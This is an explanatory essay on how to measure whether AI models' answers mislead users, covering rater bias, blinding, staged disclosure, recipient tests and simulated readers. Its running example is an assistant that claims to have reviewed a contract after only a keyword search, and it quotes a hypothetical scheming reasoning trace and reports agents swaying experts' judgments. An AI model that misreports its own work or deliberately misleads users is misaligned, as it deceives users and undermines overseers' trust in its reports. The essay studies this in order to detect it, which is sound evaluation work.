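If a senior developer decides which answers count as misleading and scores raters against those decisions, the raters may learn to predict the developer's opinion. They will get better at predicting whether answers mislead users only if their scores are based on data from users.

Feedback can fail even when it is detailed and correct. In a 1996 study of hindsight bias, Pohl and Hell showed people how far the correct answers had distorted their memory of their own earlier guesses, and they made the same error again. Feedback worked better in an experiment by West from the same year, in which people predicted how much one person would like different quilt patterns and saw that person's real rating after each prediction. As they learned more about the person's taste, they projected their own taste onto the person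 less. The feedback may have worked because it gave them information about the person that they could reuse.

### Feedback from users' own accounts

Nobody in these studies gave feedback to people who rate AI outputs, so the following design is inferred from their results. A team would collect answers and find out what real users believed after reading them. Raters would then see each answer, with whatever logs and traces they normally get, and predict what percentage of users came to believe a particular claim, for example that a contract has no exit fee. After each prediction, they would see the true percentage and a few users' own explanations, such as "It said it reviewed the contract, so I assumed it had read the whole thing."

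The percentage would serve as a score, the kind of feedback that affected later judgments in the 2021 study. The accounts would add a reason that might apply to other answers. As in any recipient test, users should say what they now believe about the contract. Their explanations of why they believe it deserve less trust because, as Eyal and colleagues note, people report their opinions fairly well but can be wrong about their own mental processes.

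The set should include both answers that mislead fewer users than raters expect and answers that mislead more. Otherwise raters could improve their scores by raising every estimate, as the students could by always answering "sincere". The set should also cover the kinds of wording raters will see at work, since asking a partner about some opinions didn't help with unrelated ones.

A team could also use the data to estimate w and correct the raters' figures without retraining them, by dividing each figure by (1 − w). An estimate of 35% becomes 70% if w is 0.5, but only 50% if w is 0.3, so a correction based on one kind of output could be badly wrong for another. The correction also can't change how a rater ranks the answers.

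How much professional raters would gain is uncertain. Most participants in the experiments on perspective-taking and feedback were students, though some were couples, members of the public or bank employees. They judged short items about friends, spouses or fictional characters, usually in a single session. Raters who label outputs every day would get far more practice, but they might forget the lesson between sessions or stop reading the users' accounts.

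The team could check whether feedback helps raters judge new answers by giving it to a randomly chosen half of them. A month later, all the raters would predict what users believed about answers that no rater had seen. If the raters who got feedback predict no more accurately than the rest, they learned only about the answers the feedback covered.

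## Blinding evaluators and testing real recipients

Training doesn't remove the knowledge that biases evaluators. A company can instead withhold that knowledge from evaluators until they have predicted what users will believe, or it can skip the predictions and ask users what they believe.

### Keeping the log out of sight

*Blinding* means withholding information from people when it could distort their judgment. In the contract example, a blinded evaluator would see the user's question and the answer, "I reviewed the contract and found no termination fee," but not the tool log, the reasoning trace or the hidden instructions.

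Loewenstein and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much blinding could help. Withholding the hint in the picture task removed 28 of the 38 points of error in students' predictions, but withholding the solution in the puzzle task removed less than a third of the error. Blinded evaluators can't project knowledge they don't have, but they can still misjudge users for other reasons.

Blinding also works only on people who don't have the information yet. A developer who wrote the hidden instructions can't forget them, so someone else has to make the prediction. That person will still know that the company is looking for misleading answers, and may read every answer with suspicion. Mixing in many ordinary answers and telling evaluators that most of the set is harmless should help.

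### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic examiners face a similar problem when they compare a suspect's fingerprint with one from a crime scene, because they may also know that the suspect has confessed. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. They changed 17% of their judgments after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. A systematic review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* counted 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, that found an influence of confirmation bias.

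A laboratory can withhold the confession because the examiner doesn't need it. The examiner does need the suspect's print, but studying it can also cause bias, because the examiner may then start to see its features in a smudged print from the scene. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter about DNA evidence, proposed controlling the order in which examiners see the evidence. The examiner first analyzes the evidence from the scene, writes down what it shows, and only then sees the suspect's sample. A later version of the method limits how far examiners may revise the first analysis and has them state how confident they are. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved toward this approach partly because it had mistakenly matched a fingerprint to a man named Mayfield, an error that an official inquiry linked to circular reasoning.

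The newest version also covers other kinds of information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, so a handwriting expert reads the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's writing. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) offers laboratories a tool for applying this approach to real cases.

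*Staged disclosure* adapts the idea to AI evaluation. Evaluators record a judgment before they see any production knowledge, and another one afterward. For the contract answer, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and answer, in the chat window | What users will think the assistant checked, and how many will believe that leaving early is free |
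| 2 | The contract | Which of those beliefs are false |
| 3 | The tool log | Whether the answer describes the assistant's work accurately |
| 4 | The reasoning trace and hidden instructions | Whether the model was trying to mislead |

People who write down a first judgment can still be swayed by what they learn later. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) recruited 252 people through an association of medical examiners. Each participant judged whether four deaths, each from a single gunshot wound, were suicides, homicides or something else. Everybody saw the same autopsy photographs, but the accompanying story and pictures of the scene pointed to suicide for some participants and to homicide for others. Some saw the autopsy photographs first and others saw the story first. They gave a verdict after each part and could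 not change it later.

The published counts, added up over the four cases without the missing answers, give these results:

| Order of information | First verdict agreed with the story | Final verdict agreed with the story |
|---|---|---|
| Autopsy, then suicide story | 13% | 68% |
| Suicide story, then autopsy | 51% | 45% |
| Autopsy, then homicide story | 60% | 80% |
| Homicide story, then autopsy | 66% | 59% |

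In the first row, most participants had already recorded a different verdict when they read the story, and many then dropped their own verdict. People who recorded a verdict before reading the story ended up agreeing with the story more often than people who read it first. That comparison is shaky because 35% to 56% of the answers were missing, depending on the case and the group. Still, the procedure clearly recorded the story's influence without preventing it.

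The participants may have been right to change their minds, because investigators often need to know the circumstances of a death to tell a suicide from a homicide. AI evaluators rarely have a similar reason to change theirs. A tool log can't affect the beliefs of a user who never sees it, so an evaluator who reads the log in stage 3 learns almost nothing new about the question in stage 1. The company should therefore use the first prediction, though it can still collect a second to measure how much the log changed the evaluator's answer.

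Some people in forensic science object to blinding, arguing that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who used a model to show that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly when irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence. Similarly, a rater who has read an incriminating trace could call an answer misleading on very little evidence from the answer itself.

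### Copy tests

Blinded evaluators still have to guess what users believe. Advertisers and regulators have long used *copy tests* to find out what an advertisement communicates. In these tests, researchers show the advertisement to members of its target audience and ask what they took from it.

A copy test needs a control group that sees the advertisement without the disputed claim, because some people agree with nearly any statement a researcher puts to them, some guess, and some already held the belief. If 40% of the people who saw a cereal advertisement think the cereal lowers cholesterol, but so do 30% of those who saw a version that never mentions health, the disputed claim accounts for only 10 percentage points.

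Researchers also ask open questions, such as "What did the advertisement tell you about the cereal?", before closed ones, such as "Does the cereal lower cholesterol, or not?" They use this order because a closed question can suggest an idea that the participant never had. But answers to open questions leave out things that people understood and didn't think worth writing down, so the two sets of answers together give a rough range for how many people took away a claim.

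### A protocol for the contract answer

A recipient test of the contract answer can follow the same pattern. Suppose a company recruits 400 renters and randomly assigns each to one of two answers:

- **Original:** "I reviewed the contract and found no termination fee."
- **Disclosing:** "I searched for the phrase 'termination fee' and got no hits; I have not read the contract."

The test then has four steps.

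1. Participants imagine that they are about to sign the 40-page contract. They see a chat window with the question and one of the answers, and can open the contract if they want to, as a real user could.
2. They answer two open questions: "What did the assistant do before it answered?" and "What would happen if you left early?" They can't return to these later.
3. They mark a list of statements as true, false or "don't know". The list includes "The assistant read the whole contract" and "Leaving early would cost nothing extra", along with several about other matters, so that it doesn't give away the purpose of the test.
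4. They learn what the assistant really did and what the contract says.

Two people sort the open replies into categories without knowing which answer each participant saw. If they knew, they might read a vague reply such as "it checked" differently depending on the participant's group.

These are invented results for the closed questions, with 200 participants in each group:

| Belief | Original answer | Disclosing answer | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
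|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant read the whole contract | 65% | 8% | 57 points | 49 to 65 |
| Leaving early would cost nothing extra | 70% | 25% | 45 points | 36 to 54 |

If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that hold a belief, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, the interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

For the second belief, this is 0.45 ± 0.087.

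After reading the original answer, 70% of participants were wrong about the cost of leaving early, compared with 25% in the disclosing group. The company could have prevented the 45-point difference by using the other wording. Some of the 25% may have assumed all along that leaving would be free, and others may have taken "no hits" to mean that there was no fee under any name. A third group, who see no answer at all, would help to separate these two explanations.

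The comparison also doesn't show which words misled readers, because the two answers differ in several ways. To test "reviewed" alone, the company would need a version that changes only that word, such as "I searched the contract and found no termination fee."

The number of participants depends mostly on how small a difference the company wants to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

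n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| False belief, original answer | False belief, disclosing answer | Participants per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 16 |
| 35% | 25% | 326 |
| 30% | 25% | about 1,250 |

Sixteen people per group would probably be enough to show that the original answer misleads more people than the disclosing one. That would be too few to estimate the size of the difference precisely, since the interval around 45 points would run from roughly 14 to 76.

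### Measuring and correcting the evaluators' bias

The company can use a recipient test to measure how accurate its evaluators' predictions are. Suppose 60 evaluators predict, before the results come in, what share of renters who read the original answer will believe that leaving early costs nothing extra. A random half of the evaluators have seen the contract and the tool log, while the rest have seen only the chat window.

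Suppose the informed evaluators predict 42% on average, the blinded ones predict 60%, and the true figure is 70%. The informed group's average is 28 points too low, but its knowledge explains only 18 of those points. The other 10 are an error that both groups make.

Full projection would mean predicting that nobody holds the false belief, so the projection weight measured from the true figure is

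w = (42 − 70) / (0 − 70) = 0.40.

Measured from the blinded evaluators' guess, it is (42 − 60) / (0 − 60) = 0.30. This is the better estimate of the knowledge's effect on people, but 0.40 is the right figure for correcting an informed evaluator's prediction because it also includes the rest of the error.

A single answer isn't enough to base a correction on. The company could run recipient tests on 60 answers, use 40 of them to find the line that best relates predictions to results, and check the line on the other 20. If the line were

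corrected estimate = 12 + 1.4 × prediction,

a prediction of 10% would become 26%, and one of 42% would become about 71%. For predictions above about 63% the line gives impossible figures of more than 100%, so in practice a curve that levels off would be better. If the corrected figures for the 20 new answers were no closer to the truth than the original predictions, the company should drop the correction.

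The 60 answers have to be a random sample of everything the evaluators judged. A company that tested only the flagged answers would learn nothing about the misleading answers the evaluators passed, which are the errors the curse of knowledge should produce most often.

### Do reasoning traces distort labels?

A variation on this design could test whether seeing a reasoning trace changes deception labels. All raters would judge the same answers, and the researchers would vary only the trace. For the contract answer, one group would see no trace. A second would see a careless one, with the line "a quick search should be enough", and a third would see a scheming one, with the line "say 'reviewed' so they don't ask how I checked." Every group would judge whether the answer would leave most readers with a false belief.

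Readers never see either trace, so their impression can't depend on which one the raters saw. Suppose 66% of raters call the answer misleading when they see no trace, 48% when they see the careless trace and 84% when they see the scheming one. The 36-point gap between the last two groups would be a distortion, and the researchers could establish this without recruiting any readers. Keysar used the same logic in the sarcasm stories, where June heard identical words in every version.

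The researchers would still need to test recipients to know which labels are right. If 70% of readers are misled, "misleading" is the correct label, and the raters who saw the scheming trace were right most often. Their accuracy doesn't show that the trace is good evidence about readers, because they might also call an answer misleading when it openly admits to the keyword search. The set therefore has to include such answers, paired with the same traces.

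Each rater could label 30 different answers, each with a randomly chosen trace. Half of the raters could also get a second box on the form for whether the model was *trying* to mislead. If the gap was smaller for them, part of the distortion probably came from raters who wanted to record bad intent and had nowhere else to do it.

### Information that evaluators should keep

Blinding can go too far. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Safe for Whom?* (2026), studied advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the model recommends a moderate calorie deficit and three or four cardio sessions a week. This advice is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

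The researchers had professionals in health care and financial advice invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each response from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. For highly vulnerable clients, responses that had scored about 5 for a generic user scored about 3. For clients with low vulnerability, the scores stayed about the same or rose slightly.

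Putting more personal details into the user's question helped only a little. When the question included five facts about a highly vulnerable client, evaluators who saw the client's full profile scored the models' new responses at almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user.

Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts, and a judge that has just read a list of someone's troubles may rate any advice lower. The study also measured safety, not false beliefs. But even if the exact scores are off, an evaluator can't judge how advice will affect a person they know nothing about.

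A workable rule is to show evaluators what the user knows, including earlier messages and any relevant personal circumstances, and to hide how the assistant produced the answer until they have made their prediction. Under this rule, evaluators would be told about the 17-year-old's anorexia treatment, because the 17-year-old knows about it, but they would not see the tool log beforehand, because the renter doesn't know about the keyword search. Similarly, a recipient test needs participants who resemble the intended users. If the contract assistant is for first-time renters, a panel of lawyers would be unsuitable even if they knew nothing about the log.

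### What users can report about themselves

Recipient tests rely on users' own reports, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested this assumption in an experiment where a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor.

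The 50 specialists analyzed data for a fictional farming cooperative, which had to decide whether to expand or end a paid advisory program. On four analytical decisions, such as whether to count every farm equally, they followed the agent 86% of the time. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that specialists who had already settled on the other option switched in 60% of cases.

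The coin flips for those four decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A fifth coin flip determined which recommendation the agent favored. It shifted the specialists' recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant.

Afterward, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but few mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They were wrong about where their reasons had come from, or at least left it out. Following the agent wasn't itself a mistake, because the specialists had no experience of farming and every option was defensible.

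They did remember most of their decisions accurately, which is more important for recipient tests because these tests ask people what they believe, not what swayed them. Comparing randomly assigned groups shows the effect of the wording without relying on introspection. Helpfulness ratings can't replace these tests, since most people in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues called the advisors with a hidden objective helpful.

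Reported beliefs also have weaknesses, since a participant may tick "true" without caring much and might read the contract more carefully with real money at stake. The company could ask participants what they would do next, such as sign, read the contract or call the landlord, because a false belief that nobody would act on is less urgent to fix.

### Simulated readers

Having AI models play the users would be far cheaper. A fresh copy of a model also has one advantage over a developer who can't forget the tool log, because it has never seen the log.

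The log has to stay out of the model's input. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested models playing characters who lacked information available to the models. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model's character, who knows no Spanish, overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. The model can interpret the Spanish, but the character should have no idea what it means. Zhang paired every scene with a version containing a different hidden fact, which made it possible to subtract lucky guesses.

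Across 11 open-weight models, characters revealed information they couldn't have understood 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech they couldn't have heard 72 points more often. Most of the models correctly answered questions about what the character could hear and understand, then used information the character lacked. Similarly, the students in Damen and colleagues' study correctly stated that Tom's friend knew nothing but still expected her to hear sarcasm.

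Five of the six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely made this error. But a low error rate could depend on incidental details. Changing the layout and wording of the input raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak of unheard speech from 0 to 21 points. Giving the model only what the character could observe was the reliable fix, and it cut the open-weight models' average leak from about 61 points to zero in a second set of scenes. A company that simulates users should therefore leave the log out of the prompt rather than include it and tell the model to ignore it.

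Even without the log, the model keeps its general ability, which can also make it a poor stand-in for a person. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) had two Gemini models take reading tests as schoolchildren. They scored almost perfectly, and the more capable model was even less like real students, whose scores vary widely. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls the underlying problem competence leakage and looks for it in 3,339 remarks by simulated young learners. A simulated renter might likewise realize at once that a keyword search can miss synonyms, because the model knows how searching works.

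The most detailed evidence on predicting what people find difficult comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* They had 21 models estimate the difficulty of questions from medical, English-language and college-admission exams, and compared the estimates with data from real test takers. The average correlation was only 0.28, and GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models generally underestimated how hard people found the questions.

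Instructing a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The models also agreed with one another more than with the human data. Unlike a panel of 20 people, a panel of 20 different models would therefore share many of the same errors, much like raters who have all read the same trace. Averaging GPT-5's estimates over several simulated student levels did raise its correlation to 0.47, but the researchers attributed this to reduced noise rather than to successful imitation of students.

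Li, Chen and colleagues call the problem a curse of knowledge, but their experiment can't show that knowing the answers caused it, because the models always saw the correct answer before estimating a question's difficulty. The models are also no longer the strongest available, and judging the difficulty of an exam question is a different task from judging what a renter will understand from one sentence.

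Simulated readers are still useful before a recipient test. A team can ask a model for ten ways to misread a disclaimer, and may well find one nobody had thought of. If the team also wants percentages from the model, it can treat the model like any other evaluator by comparing its predictions with real recipients' beliefs on a sample of answers, correcting any consistent errors, and checking the correction on answers not used to develop it.

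### Cost, debriefing and tired panels

Testing one answer on recipients is cheap, but the cost grows with each answer tested. Kempermann and colleagues paid the professionals in their study £11.20 an hour. At that rate, 400 participants who each spend five minutes on the contract test would cost about £373, before the recruitment platform's fees. Testing 1,000 answers in the same way would cost about £373,000.

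A company that only needs an average can spend much less. It could draw 100 answers at random and have 20 people read each version of each answer, for 4,000 readings at about £3,700. With percentages like those in the contract example, the average difference for those 100 answers would be accurate to within about 3 points, if all the readings were independent. The result for any single answer could easily be off by more than 20 points, so the company couldn't use this design to identify which answers to fix. It would also need somebody who knows the logs to write a disclosing version of every answer.

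Full tests make more sense for wording that a company reuses often. If a disclaimer appears under every answer the contract assistant gives, £373 is a trivial amount to spend on testing it.

Some participants will leave the test with a false belief unless the company corrects it. The contract is fictional, but people might still conclude that assistants always read whole documents. A false belief from a test of medical answers could be harmful. The company should therefore tell participants at the end which statements were false and why. This kind of correction worked, at least immediately, in the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues. A team can check its own debriefing by asking the main question again afterward.

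A good debriefing also makes the participant unsuitable for later tests. Someone who has just learned that "reviewed" meant one keyword search will be suspicious of the next assistant that claims to have reviewed something. People on paid research panels may take part in many studies a month, including other companies' studies of AI. The team can exclude its own past participants, ask the others how many similar studies they have done, and compare the responses of new and experienced participants.

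Researchers can also ask participants what they thought the study was about. Wright reports that in the farming cooperative experiment, six of the 50 specialists guessed that it was about AI's influence on decisions, though none suspected the coin flips. Dropping people who guess correctly can make the groups less comparable, because if the original answer makes more people suspicious than the disclosing one does, more skeptics are removed from the group that saw it. It is safer to keep everyone in the main result and also report the figures without the guessers.

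Users outside the panel also change. Once enough of them have paid an exit charge that an assistant missed, fewer will trust the statement "I reviewed the contract", and the 70% figure will fall even though the answer is the same. The figure could also rise if assistants become so reliable that people stop checking.
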